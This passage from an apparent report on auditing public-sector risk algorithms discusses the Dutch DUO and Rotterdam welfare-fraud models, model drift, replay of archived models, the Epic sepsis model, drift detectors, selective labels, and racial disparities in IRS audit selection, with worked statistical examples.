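The CBS figures avoided much of this problem because CBS linked the complete data before summarising them, so the totals covered every recipient. Rounding makes little difference to a group of 42,800 but matters a great deal for small groups. If CBS reports 30 selected students from one group and 20 from another, the true counts could be almost equal, at 25 and 24, or one could be more than double the other, at 34 and 15. Some of the DUO ratios have this weakness. In 2019, students in the low-risk category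 with a non-European background were reportedly 4.2 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin, but staff had selected only about 60 students from that category.

Totals also limit auditors to the questions they asked at the start. By 2019 most recipients were in vocational education, and Algorithm Audit wanted to analyse them separately. The tables did not split the risk categories by type of education, so that part of the analysis had to include university and college students too. With individual records, the auditors could have made the split themselves.

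Outsiders can seldom insist on better data. Zaccour and colleagues point out that organisations mostly grant access on their own terms, and that the new European rights of access tend to cover online platforms rather than public services. Regulators may have the legal power to demand records but lack the resources to analyse them. All three reconstructions depended on what the agency or city chose to release, even where it was responding to a freedom of information request.

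### The audits that nobody could do

Researchers can describe these three audits because enough records survived and reached outsiders. Lighthouse Reports approached authorities in several European countries, and only Rotterdam released its full model. The others refused, so outsiders can't tell whether Rotterdam's model was better or worse than theirs. Because failed attempts leave no audit to describe, these three cases don't show how often such attempts fail.

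Studies of disputed algorithms also depend on what information survives. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that critics wanted to stop, 24 of which organisations had abandoned. It divides the path to abandonment into six phases, which can overlap or repeat: discovery of a harm, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death", when the system is no longer used. The researchers chose cases partly by how much public information existed, because they needed it to establish the order of events, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. A system that an office quietly switched off, and whose files it discarded, would be unlikely to appear in the study.

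One case involved an Arkansas system that cut disabled people's hours of home care. One recipient asked the state to return to assessment by a person, and nobody in the state could explain the cuts. The state gave up the system after about three years, a court ruling, and a campaign by recipients and lawyers. This did not require a complete reconstruction of the system's past decisions.

The European cases also suggest that public bodies seldom stop using a system because of a full audit. DUO stopped using its profile in 2023, before anyone had measured how its effect on students differed by origin. Rotterdam suspended its model two years before the journalists published their tests. CNAF was still scoring households when La Quadrature du Net published the old code. In the DUO case, the measurements mattered more later, when the government had to decide how serious the discrimination had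 been.

To find out how often reconstruction fails, researchers would have to choose systems before knowing what had survived. They could pick 50 at random from the 141 discontinued systems that Dutch organisations reported to the Court of Audit in 2024 and ask for the five records on each. They would count refusals and missing files as results.

In interviews for a Dutch study of automated risk selection, public agencies said that they do not keep or share the results of their selections. In its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the interior ministry treats this as a protection, because an old risk label can't follow a person into other decisions. The study was too limited to represent all agencies, but where an agency does delete its selections, an auditor can't compare the people who were selected with those who weren't, which the auditors at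 DUO were able to do. The agencies also said that they don't mention in a decision that risk selection played a part, so the people affected may have no reason to ask for the records while they still exist.

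## Telling a changed model from changed data

The effect of DUO's profile on students with a non-European background changed between 2014 and 2019. Because the auditors had the complete scoring tables, they could tell that the students had changed and the profile had not. An auditor without the old model sees only that the results differ, and has to work out whether someone changed the model or the same model was applied to different data.

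### Four causes of a changed error rate

Suppose the invented benefits office finds that its fraud model misjudges a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2016, either by flagging honest claims or by passing fraudulent ones. The office may be receiving different cases, such as more claims from households with several earners, whose income is harder to check. The relation between the features and fraud may have changed, as it did with the invented law on second jobs. The office may also record the data differently. If investigators start to enter honest mistakes as fraud, the error rate changes even though the claimants and the model are the same. Or somebody may have changed the model, which here includes the threshold and the code that calculates the features.

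In the usual notation, X stands for the features of a claim, Y for the true outcome, and P with a subscript for the probabilities in a given year. The claims of year t then follow

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y | X)

The first factor describes which claims arrive. The second is the chance of fraud for a claim with given features. Data drift between years t and u means that P_t(X) ≠ P_u(X), and concept drift means that P_t(Y | X) ≠ P_u(Y | X). The error rate of a model f is a sum over every kind of claim x:

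Error_t(f) = Σ P_t(x) × P_t(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

The error rate can therefore change because of a change in the mix of claims, in the relation between features and outcome, or in f. A change in how staff record claims has no separate term because the auditor sees only what staff entered, not the true X and Y. A redesigned form can look like data drift, and a new definition of fraud can look like concept drift.

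Writers use the terms for drift inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), so the term includes data drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls a change in P(X) "covariate drift", and "pure" covariate drift if P(Y | X) stays the same. An auditor who finds "concept drift" in an old monitoring report should check what its writer meant by the term.

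### Replaying two models on two years of claims

A replay can separate a change in the model from the other three causes. The auditor runs the archived 2016 model and the 2026 model on the stored inputs from both years, then compares the outputs with the true outcomes.

| Share of claims each model gets wrong | 2016 claims | 2026 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 16% |
| New model | 11% | 12% |

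The office's error rate rose from 10 percent with the old model on the 2016 claims to 12 percent with the new model on the 2026 claims. If the auditor changes the data first, the error rate rises to 16 percent with the old model on the 2026 claims, then falls to 12 with the new model, so the data change adds 6 points and the model change subtracts 4. If the auditor changes the model first, the error rate rises to 11 percent with the new model on the 2016 claims, then to 12 on the 2026 claims, so each change adds 1 point.

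Both splits are correct. They differ because the new claims add 6 points to the old model's error rate and only 1 point to the new model's. This 5-point difference comes from the combination of model and data, so no calculation can attribute it to just one of them.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) met the same difficulty in *Why did the Model Fail?* when they divided one model's loss of performance among several shifts in the data. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each contribution over all possible orders. For the office, this gives +3.5 points for the data and −1.5 for the model. The average treats both orders equally, but an auditor's question may call for only one of them. An auditor judging whether the office is better off with the new model today needs the −4, because the office now has 2026 claims to process.

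The data's share still mixes three causes, and the auditor can divide it further by reweighting. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this for a model that predicts employment, built on data from one US state and used in another. It compares error rates for the same kinds of case before it considers how common each kind is. Suppose the old model's results for the benefits office look like this:

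| Household | Share of claims, 2016 | Old model's error rate, 2016 | Share of claims, 2026 | Old model's error rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earner | 80% | 7.5% | 60% | 10% |
| Several earners | 20% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

With the 2026 mix of households but the 2016 error rates, the old model would get 12.5 percent of claims wrong. The mix therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 6 points, and higher error rates within each group account for 3.5. The order matters here too, since starting with the error rates gives 3 points to each. The rise within the groups could come from a changed relation or from changed recording. To tell these apart, the auditor needs dated copies of the claim form and of the instructions to investigators. Reweighting also fails for a kind of claim that nobody made in 2016, because there is no old error rate to use.

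Statistics alone can't always show why a model's error has grown. Zhang and colleagues construct two cases in which the error grows by exactly the same amount, once because a shift in the outcome changes the feature and once because a shift in the feature changes the outcome. Their method therefore requires a diagram of what influences what, as well as the model and data from both periods.

If the office deletes the old model, the auditor loses the top row of the first table. If it deletes the old inputs, the auditor loses the left column. The 10 percent figure is in both that row and that column, so after losing either record, nobody can recalculate the figure, compute the 2-point change, or split that change. If someone wrote down the 10 percent at the time, the auditor may still be able to calculate one of the two splits, but can't check it. Customers of a hosted language model never had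 the weights, so they can run an old version only while its developer still offers it.

The example also assumes that the office knows the true outcome of every claim. In reality its labels are selective, so the old model's error rate would leave out most of the fraud it missed in 2016 and make the model look better than it was. The test claims must also be ones that neither model was trained on, since a model usually does better on its training data.

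### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals come closer to meeting these conditions. They often run a prediction model for years, and the patient's record usually shows what happened whether or not the model raised an alarm. However, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that treatment after an alarm can prevent the predicted outcome.

Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for medical records, released a model in 2018 that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With the alert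 threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

The study's main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

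The researchers attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis, although it resembles the decay of a model after release. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The low figure was still more useful to a hospital that wanted early warnings. It was also not unusual, since TechTarget reports a review of outside tests of Epic's tools in which the sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65.

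A model's performance also depends on the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the same model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different technique, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025. The four health systems used version 2 for alerts and kept version 1 running silently, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at all four systems.

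| Version 2 at each health system | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This design tests the old and new models on new data, which fills the right-hand column of the replay table. It is good evidence that version 2, once adjusted, ranks current patients better. It doesn't show how version 2 would have done on the patients of 2018. An auditor also can't directly compare Michigan's 0.63 in the first study with its 0.82 in the second, because the patients, the definition of sepsis and the model had all changed. The later study also left out 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, because version 2 gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count.

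Changing only the definition of sepsis can greatly change a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for version 2 under three official definitions, using the same 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals. Clinicians did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for public-health surveillance, 0.89 with the one common in research, and 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports. A hospital that switched definitions between two audits could therefore report a large improvement even if its patients and model had not changed.

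The unit of analysis matters even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied three other Boston-area hospitals. They measured an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they checked throughout the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. An old performance figure is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know the definition and calculation behind it.

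The version number is not enough to identify the model either. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had each adjusted version 2 to their own records, as had the hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted version. To replay "version 2" for one hospital, an auditor needs that hospital's copy. Version 1 also remains relevant, because Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, compared with 95 using version 2.

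### Replays over several years

The Care Assessment Needs score, which the VA lists in the US federal inventory, predicts which veterans will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the score with its original weights for more than five million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020. Because the model stayed fixed, any change in its results had to come from the data.

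The researchers counted the top tenth of scores as high risk. In 2016, 18.3 percent of high-risk veterans were hospitalized or died, compared with 14.3 percent in 2020. They estimated that the model wrongly rated 18,288 more veterans as high risk at the end of the period than it would have at the 2016 rate. Yet the AUROC and overall accuracy stayed stable.

Most of this decline occurred because fewer veterans went into hospital or died. Their share fell from 3.76 to 2.97 percent of all veterans, probably in part because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. The model put a tenth of veterans in the high-risk group each year, and that group contained about 48 percent of the outcomes in both 2016 and 2020. With the overall rate down by a fifth, the share of flagged veterans who went into hospital or died had to fall from 18.3 percent to about 14.5. The flags became less reliable, which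 matters to staff who act on them, but the model ranked veterans by risk almost as well as before.

Kolla and colleagues also found 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted markedly, including telehealth use and hospital admissions. When they retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, its performance drifted just as much, so a shift in an input does not show that the input caused the drift.

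An Australian study found a different kind of decline. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be admitted, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model ranked patients by risk slightly better than it had on the earlier data, with an average AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.860, but its calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies, got worse. If a model predicts an average risk of 30 percent for 100 patients and 40 are admitted, it may still rank them well, but a hospital that plans beds from the total will be ten short. The unchanged model's daily bed forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with 4 to 4.5 for versions retrained every three or six months.

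An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations from 2013 and tested them on about 1.57 million VA operations up to 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibrating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them. If the benefits office retrained its model and the average error fell, an auditor would still have to repeat the replay for each group of claimants.

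A model's age is a poor guide to how much its performance has declined. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares older suicide-risk models with new ones trained in the year of the test. With some training methods, an eight-year-old model loses more than 17 percent of its AUROC. In Hong Kong, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models trained on each year from 2008 to 2017 on patients from 2018. The oldest model still reached an AUROC of 0.85, and the model trained on 2013 data performed best.

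Changes in individual features can also partly cancel out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death in a Polish intensive-care registry differed between earlier and later years. The model still ranked patients well, but by the end of the period it predicted too many deaths. Adjusting its baseline risk could correct that without new weights.

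### What drift statistics detect

An office that can't replay its old model may still have drift statistics, which monitoring software calculates by comparing recent cases with a reference period. A common one is the population stability index (PSI). The software sorts a feature into bands and adds up, over all bands,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

In the benefits office, the share of claims from households with several earners rose from 20 to 40 percent, which gives a PSI of about 0.20. Williams and colleagues treat values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and higher values as substantial.

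*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared PSI with four other statistics on a standard dataset about people's incomes. Each simulated run lasted 30 days and used a new batch of cases every day. In some runs nothing changed, so every alarm was false. In others, Singh gradually raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years.

| Statistic | What it compares | Singh's result |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Shares of cases in each band of one feature | False alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on 1.6 days with 200 |
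| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions of one feature | Few false alarms; detected drift on up to 90% of the days that had it |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Distance between two samples across several features | Few false alarms, but almost no detection |
| Least-squares density difference | Squared difference between two estimated distributions | Few false alarms; weaker than Kolmogorov–Smirnov on small shifts |
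| Classifier test | How well a second model can tell old cases from new ones | Few false alarms with large batches; detected at most 46% |

These results come from one dataset with one kind of drift, and the low numbers of false alarms may be too favourable. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate should go off on about 1.5 of 30 days even for a single feature, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test went off on fewer than 0.5. The PSI result is still a useful warning. If a small office's log is full of daily PSI alarms, the auditor should recalculate the index on monthly or quarterly batches before concluding that anything changed.

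None of these five statistics uses the model's errors, so PSI would be the same if the office chose claims at random. The shift towards households with several earners raised the old model's error rate because the model did worse on them. If it had done equally well on both kinds of household, the PSI would still have been 0.20, but the error rate would not have changed. The model could also become less accurate after the law on second jobs while every feature kept its old distribution, and none of the five statistics would detect it.

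In the Australian emergency department, the PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023, but the frozen model's performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. An auditor could not have identified those years from the PSI alarms alone.

Other statistics track a model's errors. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) describes methods such as DDM and ADWIN, which raise an alarm when the pattern of those errors changes. These methods come closer to measuring harm, but they need true outcomes, which may arrive months later or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method for cases without outcomes, designed to ignore shifts that don't make the model worse. The paper criticises existing monitors for raising false alarms over such shifts.

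For healthcare, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate tests for a shift in the data and for a loss of performance. The benefits office would have to run the performance test on a separate schedule, because if it waited for an alarm about the inputs, it would miss the effect of the law on second jobs.

Old alarms can still help an auditor decide where to look. If the share of claims with a recent change of address doubles in a single month, a redesigned form is a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in house moves. The auditor can then ask for the forms used before and after the jump.

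## Estimating what would have happened without the system

To find out what would have happened to claimants if the benefits office had not used a model, or how much fraud the model missed, an auditor needs to compare the claims the model affected with similar claims it did not affect. Replaying an archived model can't answer either question. Few offices plan for such a comparison.

### Fraud that nobody looked for

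Selective labels also occur outside fraud checks. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. A risk score predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but the court finds out only if a judge releases the defendant before trial. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had described a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. It arises when only some patients receive the test that determines whether they have a disease.

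Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims in a year. The model flags 1,000 of them, and investigators check all of these and find 300 frauds. Nobody checks the other 9,000. The office therefore knows that 30 percent of the flags were right, but it doesn't know what share of all fraud the model caught. If m is the number of frauds among the unflagged claims, then

Share caught = 300 ÷ (300 + m)

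The model caught 100 percent of the fraud if none of the 9,000 is fraudulent, and about 3 percent if all of them are. The office's own records are consistent with any figure in that range.

A small random check narrows this range a great deal. Suppose investigators check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random and find 6 frauds, or 2 percent. That implies about 180 frauds among the 9,000, so the model caught about 300 of 480, or 63 percent. But chance could easily have produced four or nine frauds instead of six. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fraud rate runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or 66 to 387 missed frauds, which puts the share caught between roughly 44 and 82 percent. With 1,200 checks and 24 frauds, the range for the share caught would narrow to roughly 53 to 72 percent.

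The office may prefer to check more of the claims that scored just below the threshold, where it expects to find more fraud. This is a sensible use of investigators' time, but the auditor then has to know each claim's chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged claims scored between 50 and 69, and 8,000 scored lower. Investigators check 150 from each group and find 9 frauds in the first and 1 in the second. Scaling up each group separately gives about 60 and 53 missed frauds, or 113 in total. An auditor who treated the 300 checks as one simple random sample would estimate 300 missed frauds.

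An auditor can sometimes make random checks years later by drawing unflagged claims from 2018 and reopening the files. Tax records may still reveal income that a claimant failed to declare, but an inspector can no longer visit an address to check who was living there in 2018.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the fraud example, a claim was fraudulent or honest whether or not anyone checked it. In other cases, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention on the people it makes predictions about.

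Ordinary tests of a model assume a fixed source of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model. If D(θ) stands for the cases and outcomes that arise when an office uses model θ, and ℓ for the size of an error on a case z, the model's average error is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

This is the performative risk. Replacing θ changes the predictions and also the outcomes that the auditor uses to judge them.

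Suppose the benefits office has another model, which predicts who will fail to report a pay rise. The office sends a reminder to everyone whose predicted risk is 30 percent or more. In one group of claimants, 40 percent would fail to report without a reminder and 20 percent with one. The model correctly predicts 40 percent, so the office sends reminders, and 20 percent fail to report. The model now appears to overestimate the risk. If the supplier retrains it on these results, it will predict 20 percent, the office will stop sending this group reminders, and the rate will return to 40 percent.

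With a threshold of 15 percent, the office would keep sending reminders after the retraining, and the prediction of 20 percent would remain correct. Perdomo and colleagues called such a fixed point performative stability, according to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026). The model looks accurate, but the data no longer include anyone in the group who received no reminder. An official who saw the low rate could decide that the reminders were a waste of money and cancel them.

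Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a system does any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they lead to even when the model has the highest performative risk (the average error on outcomes that result from its own use) of all the models compared. Suppose one model predicts a 50 percent chance that each person in a group will fail to report, and its use leads half of them to do so. Another model predicts 20 percent, and its use leads to 20 percent. Both are correct on average, but the first has a higher average squared error (0.25 versus 0.16), and more people fail to report when it is used.

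The IRS, the US tax agency, has a related problem with its audits of people who claim tax credits. It tries to keep down the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) points out that the IRS counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer doesn't reply to its letters or replies inadequately. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up choosing the kinds of taxpayers who don't answer letters instead of those who made confirmed errors. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. GAO recommended also calculating the no-change rate without the audits that had missing or inadequate replies, and the IRS agreed.

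### Designs that recover a comparison

An auditor can't run a trial on past claims, but may find that the office's ordinary procedures treated similar people differently for reasons unrelated to their circumstances.

| Design | Main assumption | Records it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of unflagged cases | A lottery chose the cases, and a check reveals the truth | Each case's chance of selection; the result of every check, including those that found nothing |
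| Comparison around a cut-off score | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and nobody adjusts scores to get across it | Exact scores; the cut-off in force on each date |
| Staggered introduction | Without the system, outcomes at early and late adopters would have changed by the same amount | Real start dates; outcomes from before the first start, measured in the same way everywhere |
| Decision-makers of differing strictness | Chance determines who gets which case, and strictness affects people only through the decision | The person who first received each case; the rules for assigning cases |

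Suppose 14 percent of the benefits office's claimants with scores of 70 or 71, just above the threshold, fall behind with their rent within six months, compared with 10 percent of those with scores of 68 or 69. The two groups are nearly alike, so the flag probably caused most of the difference of 4 percentage points. If investigators suspended payment for 80 percent of the flagged claimants and none of the others, and the flag did harm only through suspension, a suspension raised the risk of falling behind with rent by 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 percentage points.

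This estimate applies only to claimants near the threshold, so the auditor can learn little from it about those with scores of 95. The auditor also can't use fraud as the outcome, because nobody checked the claims at 68 and 69. An unusually large number of claims at 69 would suggest that staff had altered details to spare people an investigation.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the cut-offs of a model that Wisconsin had used for almost a decade to predict which pupils might drop out. The model ranked pupils accurately by risk, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have judged it a success. Its use may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

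When organisations adopt the same model at different times, an auditor can estimate its effect by comparing them. Suppose the benefits office bought its fraud model in 2016 and a neighbouring region bought the same one in 2018. Between 2015 and 2017, wrongly paid claims fell from 5.0 to 4.2 percent at the benefits office and from 5.5 to 5.2 percent in the neighbouring region. The auditor would attribute the difference between the two falls, 0.5 percentage points, to the model. Both regions need to have measured wrong payments independently of the model, for example by random checks. The estimate would be wrong if the benefits office also hired ten investigators in 2016.

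The neighbouring region can no longer serve as a comparison once it adopts the model. If many regions adopt it at different times, the auditor shouldn't treat early adopters as an unaffected comparison group for later ones, because the model's effect on the early adopters may still be growing.

Suppose a rota assigns flagged claims to two investigators, one of whom suspends payments on 60 percent of them and the other on 40 percent. Of the stricter investigator's claimants, 15 percent fall behind with rent, compared with 12 percent of the other's. The extra 20 points of suspensions came with 3 extra points of arrears, which implies that a suspension raises the risk of arrears by 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. This estimate applies only to claimants whose payments depended on who got the file, and it holds only if the stricter investigator would also suspend everyone the other would. The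 comparison fails if a manager gives the worst cases to the strictest investigator. Since both investigators received flagged claims, it measures the effect of suspension rather than the effect of the model.

Differences in strictness can also help with selective labels. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a stricter judge would have kept in jail, so the court learns whether people like them return for trial. But even the most lenient judge may release nobody accused of certain crimes, and then the auditor can't learn whether those defendants would have returned.

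### Race and tax audits in the United States

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses random audits to study how the IRS selects people for audit. The data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014, including 780,627 that the IRS had selected for ordinary audits. They also included 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 from the National Research Program, which selects returns at random within groups and examines them almost line by line.

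The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They estimated the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first counts someone with a 70 percent probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1, and uses the slope as the difference.

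The first method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second overstates it if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. Both patterns appeared among about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where voters had stated their race. The true gap therefore probably lies between the two results.

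The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The low end of that range comes from the first method, which estimated audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others. Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and moderate incomes. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Selection was largely automatic and didn't use race.

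Black taxpayers might simply have owed more unreported tax. The ordinary audits can't settle this because of selective labels, so the researchers combined them with the random ones:

Audit rate at a given level of underreporting = (share of audited people at that level × group's audit rate) ÷ share of the whole group at that level

Only the random audits can provide the share of a whole group that underreported by a certain amount. For example, if that share is 12 percent, the IRS audits 3 percent of the group, and 20 percent of those audited underreported by that amount, then the IRS audits 5 percent of the people who underreported by that amount. Elzayn and colleagues found that this audit rate was higher for Black EITC claimants at every level of underreporting.

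They then used the random audits of EITC claimants to simulate other rules for choosing which returns to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same. Two of these rules use the amounts that the random audits uncovered. The IRS could never apply them because it doesn't know those amounts in advance, but simulating them separates the effect of an audit's goal from the effect of prediction errors.

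| How the IRS chooses EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The disparity reverses when the goal changes from finding overclaimed credits to finding all unpaid tax. Overclaims often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, an error that was more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest unpaid sums come mostly from hidden business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately non-Black. Selecting for overclaimed credits comes close to actual practice, which supports the researchers' view that the IRS's choice of goal was an important cause.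 They couldn't publish the details of the real selection model because those are confidential.

The other goal would make audits more expensive, because the share of audited EITC returns that report substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent. Auditing one of these returns costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The simulations use returns that people had already filed, so they can't show how taxpayers would change their behaviour once they noticed that the IRS was checking different things.

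### What the IRS changed

Danny Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress in September 2023 that the agency's internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. He promised substantially fewer mail audits of EITC and other credit claims, and said the IRS had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live. In an earlier letter, he had stressed that the agency used estimates of race only to study past audits and would not use them to select taxpayers for audit.

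In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported that the division that handles most Earned Income Tax Credit audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53 percent from 183,607 a year earlier. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and developed two machine-learning pilots, but it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity.

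The number of audits is a poor substitute for such a goal. If the IRS had cut both groups' 2014 audit rates by 53 percent, the rates would have fallen from 3.00 and 1.04 percent to about 1.41 and 0.49 percent. The gap would have shrunk by more than half in percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

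In September 2024, a Treasury Department advisory subcommittee called the changes promising but couldn't thoroughly assess from the available data whether they would reduce the disparity. A few months later, the Trump administration put the Treasury's Equity Hub staff on leave, which probably stalled work on bias in tax audits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025). In *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, Hood (2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. That finding is about income, so it doesn't show whether the racial disparity has changed.

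### The models that choose the random sample

The IRS has changed the random audits that made the study possible. Between 2010 and 2014 it did about 13,500 to 15,500 of them a year. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the sample was down to about 4,000 returns for 2017, and for 2019 the agency began using AI models to help choose the returns. It dropped the traditional method after 2019.

In the first part of the new method, models sort returns into groups, partly by how much an audit might reveal about new kinds of error. The IRS then picks 1,500 returns at random from these groups, giving every return some chance of selection. In the second part, which it used in 2019 and 2021, the IRS picks 2,500 of the remaining returns, favouring those where it expects a large change in tax. Treating all 4,000 as a plain random sample would overestimate how much tax people fail to report, as in the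 example of claims that scored just below the threshold.

GAO found in 2024 that no set of IRS documents was complete enough for an analyst to run or update the models. Drafts listed possible designs but not which ones the agency had chosen. Finished documents told analysts to split the data without saying how. Officials said they considered the new method a pilot, although the IRS had already abandoned the old one. A future auditor would need the missing details to work out how many taxpayers each audited return represents.

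The IRS has since fixed much of this. By August 2025 it had documented the design choices, technical specifications and rules for updates, and GAO had closed three of its six recommendations. A process for validating the models was on hold because of other priorities.

Better documents can't make up for a smaller sample. The traditional sample included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, compared with fewer than 500 in the new one. Other things being equal, cutting a sample to a fifth of its size makes the margin of error about 2.2 times as wide, and the loss of precision is worst in comparisons between groups of claimants. The IRS is looking at ways to combine random audits with ordinary ones, but that brings back the problem of selective labels.

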